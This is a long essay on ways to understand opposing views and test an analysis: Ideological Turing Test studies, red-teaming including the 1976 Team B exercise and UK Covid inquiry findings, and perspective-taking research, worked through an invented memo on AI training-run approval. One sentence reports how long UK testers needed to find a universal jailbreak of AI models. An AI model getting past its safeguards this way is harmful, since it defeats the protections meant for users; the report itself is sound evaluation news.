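| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
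| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |

Under the relative rule, about 71% of imitations passed on veganism, 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines, with little difference between the two sides of any dispute. (The pass rate for vaccine supporters does not fit the rule. Genuine arguments against vaccines averaged 5.57, which rounds to 6, so the rate should be the same in both columns.) Under the absolute rule, non-vegans appear far better at the test than vegans, but Brand and colleagues show that this difference comes from the raters. Vegans tend to agree strongly with arguments for veganism, whoever writes them, while non-vegans are mostly indifferent to arguments for either side.

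Brand and colleagues see high mutual understanding in these results, though they concede that the pass rates could also mean that believers are surprisingly bad at pleasing their own side. The averages are easier to interpret, and on a seven-point scale, imitations of Leavers, Remainers, vegans and non-vegans scored within 0.3 of a point of genuine ones. The gaps on vaccines were larger, at about 0.6 and 0.75 of a point.

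People who passed also took a kinder view of their opponents, at least on Brexit and veganism. The vaccine arguments came from an earlier study that had not asked about opponents. The difference on Brexit was small, with 41% of those who passed rejecting the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, the difference depended on the rule for passing. Under the absolute rule, 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative rule, the figures were 58% and 56%. This is probably because the absolute rule failed most vegans and passed most non-vegans, and vegans are more inclined to think the other side immoral. If so, the larger gap mostly reflects which side people were on.

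People who read a lot about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, did not pass more often, though Brand and colleagues had expected them to. On vaccines, people who often talked to opponents passed slightly less often. On veganism, people who read or talked a lot also passed slightly less often, but only under the absolute rule, and the researchers suspect that this is because vegans discuss veganism more than other people do. They also point out that people may misreport how much they read, and may read only their own side. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that a few more conversations with opponents will be enough.

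### Agreeing with an argument and believing its author

Voters in Caplan's chat room try to identify an impostor, but raters in this study only reported how much they agreed with a sentence. People can easily agree with a sentence from an obvious impostor or disagree with one from an ally. Non-vegans rated arguments for veganism 4.55 on average, slightly higher than arguments against it. A vegan who ignored the instructions and argued for veganism would therefore have scored about as well as one who imitated a non-vegan perfectly.

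Asking for agreement also penalises reasons that are real but not widely shared. One of the arguments in the study was "I am scared of needles." A vaccine refuser who doesn't fear needles will disagree with it, even if she knows people who refused for that reason. Daniel's complaint about rented computers would also score poorly among companies that own theirs. Brand and colleagues intended the test to favour common reasons, because they think open-mindedness involves knowing the range of things the other side says. But an analyst who aimed for a high score would leave out Daniel's complaint, even though it was what made him worth listening to.

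The researchers also edited what people wrote. Many had written about their opponents in the third person, and some had added insults. One called people who refuse vaccines idiots for thinking they would become magnetic. The researchers put everything into the first person and removed the insults so that raters would respond only to the argument. This was sensible for their purpose, but in a chat room that remark would have quickly exposed its writer as an outsider. The pass rates therefore measure how well people know the other side's reasons, and they are very little evidence of whether people could pass for one of its members.

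### Trying to spot the impostor

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, in Experimental History, describes a study by Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols that is closer to Caplan's idea. In 2019 they asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They assigned the opening at random, so about half the writers had to lie. A writer earned a bonus if most readers believed the statement. Then 746 other Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, earning more money for more correct guesses.

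Republican and Democratic readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from fake ones. They were no more accurate with their own party than with the other, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those of moderates. Writers could not predict how convincing their own statement would be.

Either the impostors were very good or 100 words are too few to catch anybody. One reader of the study took the second view, pointing out that anyone can write "I am a Republican" and that Turing's original test allows questions. A statistical model identified about 70% of statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that people failed to notice. Mastroianni and his colleagues agree that longer statements or a live conversation might be harder to fake, but add that real believers might also look suspicious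 under questioning. They also mention a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, so success may depend on the topic.

The readers also called too many statements real. This is a problem for any version of the test, because approval from judges who believe almost anyone is weak evidence that an impostor stated the view well. Judges need to show that they can catch bad impostors before anyone relies on their approval.

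### The test as a way to reduce hostility

*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) focuses more on how trying to pass the test affects people than on who passes. The study randomly assigned 203 participants, mostly students at an American university, to defend either their own opinion or the opposite one on divisive questions such as abortion law.

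Of these, 151 took part in debates. Each was paired with someone who had started with the same opinion, and one of the two had to pretend to hold the opposing view. They prepared for 25 minutes and then argued for another 25 in an anonymous chat. The other 52 wrote an essay instead. At least three fellow participants judged each debate or essay, guessing who was pretending and choosing the better argument. To win a bonus, a participant had to seem both sincere and persuasive.

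Participants rated how warmly they felt towards someone who disagreed with them on the issue before the session, just after it and two to six weeks later. Those who wrote an essay for the other side felt 0.45 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers were spread) warmer just after the session, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who debated for the other side were 0.37 of a standard deviation warmer at the follow-up. This is only weak evidence that debating has a more lasting effect than essay writing, because the researchers ran the debates a year before the essays and did not assign people to one or the other at random. Among the debaters, they also could not detect a difference in warmth between people who had argued for the other side and those who had argued for their own.

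Opinions on the issue itself moved more. At the follow-up, people who had written for the other side had shifted towards it by 0.73 standard deviations, and people who had debated for it had shifted by 0.50. This fits Hannon's worry that adopting a view for a while makes it feel more reasonable.

Participants whom the judges found sincere or persuasive did not change more than the rest in warmth or opinion. Gamba and colleagues conclude that preparing the argument matters more than winning. If so, a team that only wants to reduce hostility in a dispute can skip the judging. It may still have trouble finding volunteers, because only 20% to 36% of participants, depending on the group, said they would probably do it again without compensation.

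### Testing the memo's author

Suppose the analyst has heard about the rented computers and wants to know whether she now understands the small AI companies that oppose her memo. She first has to decide whose view to imitate, because the memo has several kinds of opponent. Daniel thinks outside approval goes too far, but someone who wants to outlaw superintelligent AI might oppose the memo because approval would let some runs go ahead.

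She poses as the owner of a small AI company who opposes the approval rule. She joins five real owners in a chat room, each known only by a number. A colleague chooses the five, since she would be tempted to pick people who match her idea of an opponent. The judges are 30 other owners who also oppose the rule. The legislature's staff would be easier to recruit as judges, but they may expect small companies to complain about red tape in general, in which case they would accept a stereotype.

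After an hour of questions, each judge votes for the person they think is the impostor. If the judges guessed independently and at random, she would expect five of the 30 votes and would get nine or more about one time in twenty, so eight or fewer would be a reasonable pass mark to set in advance. To check whether the judges can spot an impostor, her colleague could run the same test with someone who has read only the memo. If that person also passes, her own pass means very little.

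The questions matter more than the voting rule. An owner might ask whether she would rather wait for an approval guaranteed within a fortnight or have inspectors stop the run halfway through. She would choose the inspectors if she followed her old steelman, and everyone in the room who rents computers by the week would know that she had never paid for a run. She would also have to say convincingly that companies test their models properly before release, if the owners believe that, although she thinks many companies don't.

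An easier test is for the analyst to read Daniel a summary of his position and ask what she got wrong. A reader of Econlib described debates at the Long Now Foundation in which each speaker had to restate the opponent's position until the opponent was satisfied, and participants in research on AI risk have likewise written summaries of each other's views. Asking Daniel directly is a weaker test than the chat room because he would know who she was and might be too polite to object. But she could do it this afternoon, and he could tell her what she missed, which she couldn't learn from a count of votes.

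### Passing the test and being right

An analyst who could pass as a small developer would have learned what small developers think. That could help her forecast whether they will fight the memo, comply with it or look for a way round it, although people do not always act on the reasons they give. She would not learn from this whether larger training runs produce dangerous abilities, and the owners' approval is not evidence either way.

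The studies also cast doubt on Caplan's inference from how well people do on the test to which position is right. If a view is less likely to be right when people can explain it and still reject it, then success by both sides makes both views less likely to be right. Leavers and Remainers imitated each other about equally well, but that can't show that leaving the European Union and staying in it were both mistakes. His rule could help only when one side passes and the other fails, and even then the result may depend more on how complicated the views are than on which is right. One of Smith's readers pointed out that a believer in alien spacecraft could easily pass as a sceptic by saying that nobody has ever produced good evidence of them, while the sceptic would have to learn a whole mythology. Similarly, Zack Davis couldn't pass for a believer in extrasensory perception, but that doesn't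 suggest he is wrong about it.

Trying to take the test might also improve accuracy by making people less extreme. Suppose two people give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same event, then move to 0.7 and 0.3 after each spends an hour arguing for the other side. If the event happens, the first person's Brier score worsens from 0.01 to 0.09, the second's improves from 0.81 to 0.49, and their average improves from 0.41 to 0.29. But they would have gained as much by moving their answers the same distance towards 0.5 without hearing any arguments. And the participants in the study by Gamba and colleagues were randomly assigned a side to argue for, so those who started out right were as likely to be talked out of their view as those who started out wrong.

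None of the three studies asked people to forecast events outside the experiment. To find out whether people who pass an Ideological Turing Test are also better judges of the world, researchers would have to give the same people the test and a set of forecasting questions. They would also need to control for each person's prior knowledge of the subject, which could raise both scores.

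## Red-teaming, or assigning people to attack an analysis

In red-teaming, an analyst gives her work to other people to attack, whereas in steelmanning or an Ideological Turing Test she does the hard thinking herself. The name comes from war games in which a red team plays the enemy. WiredGov's *Red Teaming Handbook* gives the British definition, which adds that the purpose is to reach a better-informed decision or make a more robust product.

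Red-teaming an AI model works more like a security test. In *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), a red team is a firm that legally attacks a client's systems. According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, British testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works on almost any request, and later needed several hours. Everyone can see whether such an attack has worked. But when critics attack a memo, they claim that a premise is false, the analyst replies that it is true, and somebody has to judge between them. Most of the rules for red-teaming an analysis are about who judges and what happens next.

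### Five ways to attack an analysis

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a guide to structured methods for intelligence analysts, explains that analysts use these methods because their information is incomplete and ambiguous and because the human mind has limits. Five methods are common, and a red team may use several.

Knowt's *Analytic Techniques Review*, a set of study notes, divides a devil's advocate's work into three steps. The advocate writes out the main judgement with its assumptions and evidence, picks the assumptions that look easiest to challenge, and checks the information behind them for doubtful sources, deliberate deception and gaps. An advocate reviewing the invented memo might pick the claim that competing companies will not hold back voluntarily and look for companies that have. One person can do this in a day or two.

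A rival team analyses the same evidence independently. It would receive the analyst's data on training runs and the question "What should the legislature do about large training runs?", but ideally not her answer. This takes far more work than appointing a devil's advocate. If the team and the analyst disagree, readers learn that the evidence allows more than one conclusion. If they agree, both may still be wrong, because any gaps in the evidence affect both.

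In a premortem, the team assumes the plan has failed and writes down why. The leader might say, "It is 2029. The legislature passed the rule and it did no good. What happened?" Everyone writes alone for ten minutes, and the leader then collects one reason at a time from each person, so that the most senior person doesn't settle the matter by speaking first. Junior staff who may hesitate to tell their director that a plan will fail can easily explain a failure everyone has agreed to imagine.

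To check key assumptions, the team lists every claim that must be true for the conclusion to hold, including unstated ones. For each claim, the team asks how sure it is, what would make the claim false, and whether the conclusion would still hold if it were. The memo tacitly assumes that a training run is a single continuous computation. If a company can stop a run and start another from where it left off, it can keep each run under the size limit, and the limit may not restrict anyone.

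Finally, someone can play an adversary and try to defeat the plan. An engineer playing a company that wants to avoid approval might train a model to just below the limit, pause, and resume the next week under a new project name. This shows that the rule has a loophole, but whether a real company would use it depends on costs and motives the engineer may have guessed wrong.

A premortem or an assumptions check works well on a half-written plan, but a rival team has to start before the first team's answer has spread through the organization.

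### A red team for the memo

Under the revised memo, assessors check whether companies are ready instead of predicting which training runs are dangerous. The memo also adds inspections during training and allows a run to go ahead if the company hears nothing within two weeks.

A legislative committee wants someone to attack this version before voting. Its clerk writes a one-page brief that asks critics what would make the rule fail or do more harm than good. The clerk also allows them to say that the memo addresses the wrong question.

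The clerk chooses the critics, because the analyst would be tempted to pick people whose objections she can already answer, and a committee member who hates the memo would pick people certain to condemn it. The clerk recruits an engineer who has managed training runs, a former medicines regulator, an economist who studies small companies and a campaigner who thinks the rule is too weak. Before reading the memo, each writes down what they expect to conclude. A retired judge with no position on AI chairs the group.

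The critics see the memo, its sources, the spreadsheet behind its numbers, the earlier draft and the testimony from the hearing. They can question the analyst for an hour. They don't see each other's notes until each has written a list of faults. They may not rewrite the memo, because they would then have their own text to defend.

The analyst has two weeks to answer every finding in writing, and her director signs the answers so that the think tank is responsible for them as well.

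| Finding | The analyst's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The approval office can finish one review a fortnight, or 26 a year. If 40 runs need one, at least 14 will go ahead unexamined | Accepted | Company fees will pay for more assessors, and the office must publish how many runs went ahead by default |
| A company can divide one large run into several small ones | Accepted | The limit applies to all the computing used on a model, however many runs it takes |
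| The memo describes nine runs that produced abilities nobody expected, but does not say how many runs produced none | Accepted. She finds 51 | The memo now claims that some large runs produce unforeseen abilities |
| Companies will train their models abroad | Rejected, because the rule could cover any model sold in the country | Unresolved |

The engineer replies to the last answer that a rule applied at the point of sale would come too late because, by the memo's own argument, a dangerous model can do harm inside the company before anyone sells it. The chair records that the analyst has not met this objection, but he does not rule for either side. The committee receives the memo, the findings, her answers and his note together.

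The UK government planned a similar arrangement for reviewing its preparations for national emergencies. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), panels of experts under a chair from outside government would read plans and interview the officials responsible for them, then send recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the department in charge of the risk. The government promised to publish the panels' conclusions and what it had done in response, except where it has to keep something secret. The panels were to start work in April 2026, after a pilot.

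The clerk can also collect a little evidence on accuracy. Before the review, the analyst gave a probability of 0.3 that more than 40 runs would exceed the limit next year. After talking to the engineer, she gives 0.6. If more than 40 do, her Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.16, and if they don't, it worsens from 0.09 to 0.36. One question is weak evidence, but without both probabilities nobody could tell afterwards whether the engineer had improved her forecast.

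### Team A and Team B

The best-known rival team worked for the CIA in 1976. US intelligence agencies regularly produced a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wanted an independent check on it, and George H. W. Bush, the new director of central intelligence, agreed. *Remembering Team B*, published by Militarist Monitor, a site critical of the exercise, lists three outside panels, which studied Soviet missile accuracy, Soviet air defences and Soviet aims. People usually mean the third panel by "Team B". Team A was the agencies' own analysts.

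The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that the panel first met on 18 August under Richard Pipes, a Harvard specialist on the Soviet Union. *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*, a CIA list, dates the panel's 55-page report to 1 December and the official estimate of Soviet strategic forces to 21 December.

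Team B concluded that the official estimates had understated the Soviet threat. According to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, the panel thought the estimates had greatly understated the resources available to the Soviet military, which it believed did not face the same financial limits as Western forces. It also expected new and improved weapons to make a drastic difference. The panel criticised the CIA's methods as well as its conclusions. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report with a favourable introduction, lists the faults the panel found, including mirror-imaging (assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned as Americans would) and looking at each weapons programme in isolation.

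Those may well have been real faults, but finding a fault in an estimate doesn't show which way the estimate is wrong, or by how much. Suppose an agency assumes that its opponents think as it does, and so predicts that they will build 300 bombers. A rival team rejects the assumption and predicts 500. The opponents build 250. The rival team was right to reject the assumption, but its prediction was off by 250, while the agency's was off by 50.

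The choice of Team B's members made an error in one direction more likely. Powerbase's *Team B* quotes the historian Raymond Garthoff, who thought it unsurprising that the team's "ominous assumptions" led to more ominous findings. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) similarly found that the advisory board and the director had set up the exercise so that the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion. Under the agreed terms, the panel was supposed to produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort criticising much earlier estimates. Somebody also leaked one-sided accounts to the press, which in the committee's view further reduced the value of the experiment. The committee thought the official estimates still needed improvement in several important respects, too.

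The CIA wasn't sure what to make of the B Team's report either. The agency's draft internal memorandum, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), was written to decide whether people should revere the report, discard it or take it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

Russian sources have not ended the argument. The encyclopedia article quotes a defender who admits that Team B made mistakes of its own but believes that Russian sources show it was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". That verdict is so general that Team B could have been right about Soviet nuclear strategy and still badly wrong about particular weapons. To find out which team was more accurate, a historian would have to list the claims on which the two documents of December 1976 differed and compare each with the Soviet record. Garthoff's remark about assumptions doesn't settle the question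 either, since people with pessimistic assumptions are sometimes right.

Team B may have had considerable influence whether or not its analysis was accurate. According to Powerbase, Team B member Paul Nitze later helped found a pressure group, some of whose members went on to work in the Reagan administration. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked whether the outside experts had contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s.

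### What US law requires

The US Congress made red-teaming a duty of the intelligence agencies in 2004. Section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the new Director of National Intelligence 180 days to set up a process for "alternative analysis", which the act says is commonly called red-team analysis. The director also had to name a person or body to ensure that agencies carried it out "as appropriate". The provision was still in the law in December 2025. Thomas Fingar, the first official to oversee analysis across the agencies under the new system, traces the law in *From Mandate to Results* to the attacks of September 2001 and the war in Iraq.

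The words "as appropriate" leave agencies a lot of discretion. An agency could reasonably skip red-teaming for a routine report, but it could also skip it for a report whose conclusion the president likes. The director had to report to Congress once on how he had set up the process, and section 1017 does not require agencies to respond to what their critics find.

Section 1019 is more specific. It made checking the quality of finished intelligence a separate job, and whoever holds it may not help produce any of the reports. Reviews should examine whether a report separates the underlying intelligence from the analysts' assumptions, expresses uncertainty properly and includes alternative analyses where appropriate. A reviewer with no reports of their own has less reason to go easy on colleagues who might review them next. For the same reason, the memo's critics may not rewrite it.

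### The British handbook and the Covid inquiry

British guidance on red-teaming began in the armed forces, with a guide the Ministry of Defence first issued in 2010. The third edition, the *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), is meant for civilians as well. Its first part is for anyone who has to solve problems and make decisions, and its second is for organisations considering a formal red team. The ministry's announcement, *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021), states that formal teams are not the edition's central theme. Teaching everyone to question their own plans takes few resources and can be done before a plan is settled, but it does little about errors that a whole office shares. The ministry has a separate unit for those errors, the Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which gives the defence secretary independent advice, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023).

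The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that nobody had been responsible for independently assessing whether the bodies that prepared the country for emergencies were doing the right things. Its ninth recommendation was that all four governments in the UK should use red teams from outside government and the civil service to challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind their emergency planning.

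In its reply, the UK government (2025) agreed that red teams were effective. It promised to strengthen its central red-teaming capability and to make clear when departments should use it. It also said that more than 680 civil servants had taken a course covering red-teaming and groupthink in the previous six months. It did not expressly promise to bring in red teams from outside, and Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* called ministers "non-committal" on the point. The government did offer other kinds of outside challenge, including eight permanent expert groups to review its assessment of national risks. Each group would have an independent chair and set its own agenda.

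By July 2025, the Cabinet Office had scheduled a red-teaming pilot for that autumn and a full review of the country's ability to respond to emergencies for early 2026. A broader capability under the Government Office for Science was due in autumn 2026. Departments would call on it case by case, but those with weak plans may be the least likely to do so. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) reported in January that Scottish ministers were still working with the UK Government on red-teaming capacity and had held workshops with academics, practitioners and people with experience of emergencies.

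### Hand-picked critics, ritual dissent and ignored findings

Whoever chooses the critics can largely determine the result. Bringing in outsiders, the usual remedy and the one the Covid inquiry recommended, doesn't solve this if they lean the same way, as the outsiders on Team B did. So the person who chooses should be neither the analyst nor a known opponent of the analysis, and should look for critics who disagree with each other. If there is money for only one panel, its members can at least record their views beforehand, as the memo's critics did. A larger budget would pay for a second panel that leans the other way. If the CIA had also given its files to a panel of people who thought the Soviet threat was exaggerated, and both panels had found the official estimate too low, the finding would have been much harder to attribute to the panels' assumptions.

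Red-teaming can also become a formality. An organisation that has to review every plan may schedule the review a week before publication and invite a colleague who doesn't want to make trouble. The colleague raises three objections, somebody writes them down, and the plan goes out unchanged, but everyone can now say it survived a red team. One remedy is to hold fewer reviews, while the author can still change her mind. Another is to use authentic dissent, which comes from people who hold the opposing view. They will be annoyed if nobody answers them, whereas a devil's advocate might be content to have played the part. Psychologists have compared the two in experiments. Dissenters inside an organisation may also need protection. The 2004 law provides for an official whom analysts in the intelligence director's office can approach about bias or political pressure, and who can start an inquiry.

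Even a good review is useless if nobody acts on it. The Covid inquiry described this happening after two emergency rehearsals, which, like red teams, produced lists of things to fix. One of them, Exercise Alice, tested in February 2016 how England would cope with an outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease that had reached South Korea the year before. It led to twelve actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's response and a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and completed neither of those two. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of how Asian countries had responded might have allowed it to start building testing systems earlier.

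In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu pandemic. The conclusion was that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Ministers discussed pandemic flu the following February and agreed on further work, but the inquiry found no reference to that conclusion at their meeting.

The remedy is to make someone responsible for each finding and set a deadline. For emergency exercises, the inquiry recommended publishing the findings within three months and, within six, a plan listing each step and the body responsible for it. The government replied that a report on one of its largest exercises might take up to a year. Publication at least lets outsiders see which findings remain unanswered, as the committee could see that the analyst had no good reply about training abroad.

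The inquiry criticised Cygnus for not looking beyond flu and the scenario it was given. Even if deadlines had made officials act on every finding, they could still have had no plan for a different kind of virus.

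## Whether imagining another person's view reveals what they think or will do

An engineer who plays a company trying to avoid the approval rule has to guess what a real company would do. The usual advice is to imagine oneself in the company's place. Psychologists call this perspective-taking and distinguish it from perspective-getting, which means asking the other person for their view. The analyst could have learned about Daniel's rented computers by asking him, but it is less clear that she could have learned about them by imagining herself as the owner of a small AI company.

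She might want to know what Daniel thinks or what he will do if the rule passes. Researchers have tested these two kinds of prediction separately.

### Taking a perspective and getting one

Most people expect perspective-taking to work. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of social insight to 336 people online and asked who would do better, people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes or people given no special instructions. About 68% chose the first group and 16% the second.

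The researchers ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers. They tried to identify the emotion in photographs of faces, postures or eyes, tell real smiles from fake ones, or spot lies in short videos. In most of the next nine, people predicted how much their romantic partners liked activities such as bowling and doing the dishes, or strangers who had just met predicted each other's reactions to films, jokes and works of art.

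When judging strangers in pictures and videos, people told to take the stranger's perspective worked more slowly and found the task harder, but were slightly less accurate. In the first experiment, they named 17.9 of 24 emotions correctly, against 19.1 in the control group. Across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 of a standard deviation. Few of the individual differences were statistically significant, and one significant result favored perspective-taking, so the experiments are better evidence that the instruction doesn't help than that it lowers accuracy.

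Perspective-taking did make people less egocentric. In one puzzle, Vicki puts her violin in a blue box and goes out, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants knew about the move but Vicki did not, and perspective-takers were less likely to expect her to look in the red box. But relying less on one's own view improves a guess only if something better replaces it. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately by giving their own. They also warn that researchers often pick topics on which two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, are known to differ, so that anything that moves a guess away from the guesser's own opinion looks like insight.

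The last experiment compared imagining with asking, in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. In each couple, one partner predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements, and a control group used any method they liked.

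| What the predictor did | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking nearly doubled the number of exact answers, but it barely affected how sure people felt. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who had asked about every statement rated their confidence at 7.6, compared with 7.3 in the control group. People who could ask about only half the statements became more accurate on that half but did no better than the control group on the rest. The statements were meant to be unrelated, and opinions about AI policy are probably more closely related. Still, an analyst who has asked Daniel about deadlines shouldn't assume she now knows his view of inspections.

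Unsurprisingly, people predict an answer better after hearing it. Eyal and colleagues themselves compare the askers to students who get the exam answers from their teacher. The result for imagining another person's view matters more to a policy analyst, because imagining failed even among people who had a decade of knowledge to draw on.

The control groups were also trying to work out what somebody else thought, so the experiments don't show what happens when a person who would otherwise have ignored the other side stops to consider it. Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective-taking might prompt a politician to use what he already knows about voters. Similarly, an analyst who had overlooked small companies would gain from being reminded of them. A later review by Epley and Eyal, *Through a Looking Glass Darkly*, concludes that perspective-taking is likely to increase accuracy "only in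 very specific circumstances", though they were also two of the three researchers behind the experiments.

### How often people ask

Researchers at Tilburg University tested whether people ask about another person's perspective when they can, in three studies reported in *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021). In the first, 46 people predicted how happy a partner would be with various divisions of money. They knew they could write to the partner at any time in an open chat window, but only 12 asked about the partner's feelings. Those 12 predicted no better than the rest, perhaps because most people feel much the same about getting the smaller share.

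In the second study, participants guessed what a partner would think ten products cost. Of the 66 who were free to ask, 15 asked about every product and 25 asked about one or none. Participants who knew the real prices, and knew that their partner didn't, had reason to distrust their own view as a guide, but they asked no more often than the others. Having the chance to ask still reduced the average error to 29 euros, compared with 37 for participants without a chat window. Participants told to ask about every product were off by 32 euros, which was not reliably better than having no chat window. They could not ask for the price itself, and the researchers suspect that the instructions felt artificial.

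The third study repeated the couples experiment with 160 pairs of friends on video calls. The experimenter left each pair alone for five minutes, and 80 of the predictors could use the time as they pleased. They asked about 8.75 of the 21 statements on average, and only ten asked about all of them. Half of the 80 had just heard that research showed asking was the best method. They asked about an average of 10.3 statements, compared with 7.2 for the others, a difference that could have arisen by chance. The more statements people asked about, the more accurate they were.

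Predictors who expected to do well asked fewer questions, although their confidence had no relation to their accuracy. The recordings suggest that some also held back from asking because they thought it was too easy or wanted to manage without help. One predictor read out a statement about the friend's own habits and began to answer it, until the friend objected, "Hey, I have to answer that."

The participants had little at stake, and guessing a friend's opinions may have felt like a game in which asking was cheating. A policy analyst has better reasons to ask, but she may feel that she already knows what her opponents will say, especially if she has argued with them for years. These results suggest that this feeling is very weak evidence that she is right.

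### Forecasting what people will do in a conflict

Predicting what someone will do is different from predicting what they think. Daniel may hate the approval rule and still comply with it because his investors insist. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested whether people could forecast decisions by thinking about how each party to a conflict would see the situation, a method they call role thinking. They used nine real conflicts whose outcomes they knew. They counted 103 of the forecasters, all second-year organisational behaviour students, as novices and the other 27, all naval postgraduate students, as experts.

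The novices chose the actual decision 33% of the time and the experts 31%, compared with 28% for random guessing. When groups of novices role-played the same conflicts with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

The novices and the experts each made just over 100 forecasts. Even if every forecast is treated as independent, the experts' 31% is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 40%. Role thinking may therefore help a little, but is very unlikely to do as well as acting out the conflict.

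Earlier work had found much the same gap. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a comment on Green's first comparison of methods, Armstrong noted that role-playing beat the other methods in five of six situations and made half as many errors as unaided judgement. Game theorists, who study conflicts mathematically, had done surprisingly badly, and Green wondered whether the choice of conflicts had been unfair to them. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), he added three conflicts of the types game theorists preferred. They did better, but over eight conflicts they were right 31% of the time, compared with 32% for students using their own judgement and 62% for students who acted the conflicts out.

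Experts were also no more accurate when they were confident. Innovations Report's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a study in which experts' high-confidence forecasts of such decisions were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41%. With only 68 forecasts in one group and 35 in the other, the difference may be due to chance.

These results all come from Green, Armstrong and people who worked with them, and the studies reuse many of the same conflicts. Testing more students would give a more precise success rate for those conflicts but wouldn't show how well role-playing works on others. The choice of conflicts could also have favoured role-playing. If researchers tend to pick disputes that ended surprisingly, anyone who reasons sensibly from the facts will do badly, and role-playing's advantage will look larger than it would in ordinary disputes.

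The role-players also worked in groups, while the role thinkers and most other forecasters in such studies made individual judgements, so some of the gain might come from discussion. Researchers could test this by giving groups of the same size the same information and time, but asking them to discuss what the parties would do instead of playing them.

### Why interaction might help

A person forecasting alone has to guess how one side will react, how the other will respond to that reaction, and so on. If two sides take three turns each and have three options each turn, the dispute could go 3⁶, or 729, ways, which is too many for anyone to think through. Role-players follow only one of these paths, but each step responds to what another person has just said or done.

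Role-players can also surprise each other. When the analyst imagines a meeting between a regulator and a small company, she decides what both sides say, using only what she knows. In a role-play, the person playing the company may walk out, offended by a remark that the analyst would have thought harmless.

Being in a situation may also provide information that thinking about it does not. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed someone's emotional reactions to a series of pictures, either by watching a video of the person's face or by looking at the pictures. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate. A student who has to answer an ultimatum within ten minutes is in a roughly similar position, because she can consult her own reaction to the pressure instead of guessing someone else's.

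Role-playing should work only if the simulated situation closely matches the real one and the players react much as the real parties would. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises that the exercise match the real situation in key respects and that the players be somewhat similar to the people they represent. Writing for Knowledge at Wharton, he explains that participants got a short description of their role before they read about the situation, so they read about it from that party's perspective.

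Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes a government use of the method, in which senior American officers role-played the bombing of North Vietnam. The exercise suggested that not bombing would give better results than either limited or full-scale bombing, but the administration ignored it. The case doesn't show that role-playing gave the right answer, because the United States did bomb North Vietnam and nobody observed what would have happened otherwise.

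### When imagining an opponent hardens or moderates views

People often recommend perspective-taking to make someone more open to the other side, whether or not it improves their predictions. Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker tested this in three experiments with 2,734 people. They started from the finding that people can persuade themselves by writing arguments for a view they reject. Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) explains that writing such arguments and taking an opponent's perspective each seem to work, but the benefit disappears when people do both at once. Participants who imagined themselves as an opponent while writing the opponent's arguments became less receptive to the view and changed their minds less.

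According to the Institute for Public Relations, the researchers' explanation is that people who imagine someone with different values write arguments that appeal to those values, and then find the arguments unconvincing. Suppose the analyst cares most about public safety. Imagining herself as Daniel, she writes that entrepreneurs should be free to build what they like, which doesn't persuade her. If she imagines a safety engineer who opposes the memo, she might write that approval paperwork would take time away from testing, and this could change her mind. In the experiments, the effect was weaker when the imagined opponent shared the participant's values.

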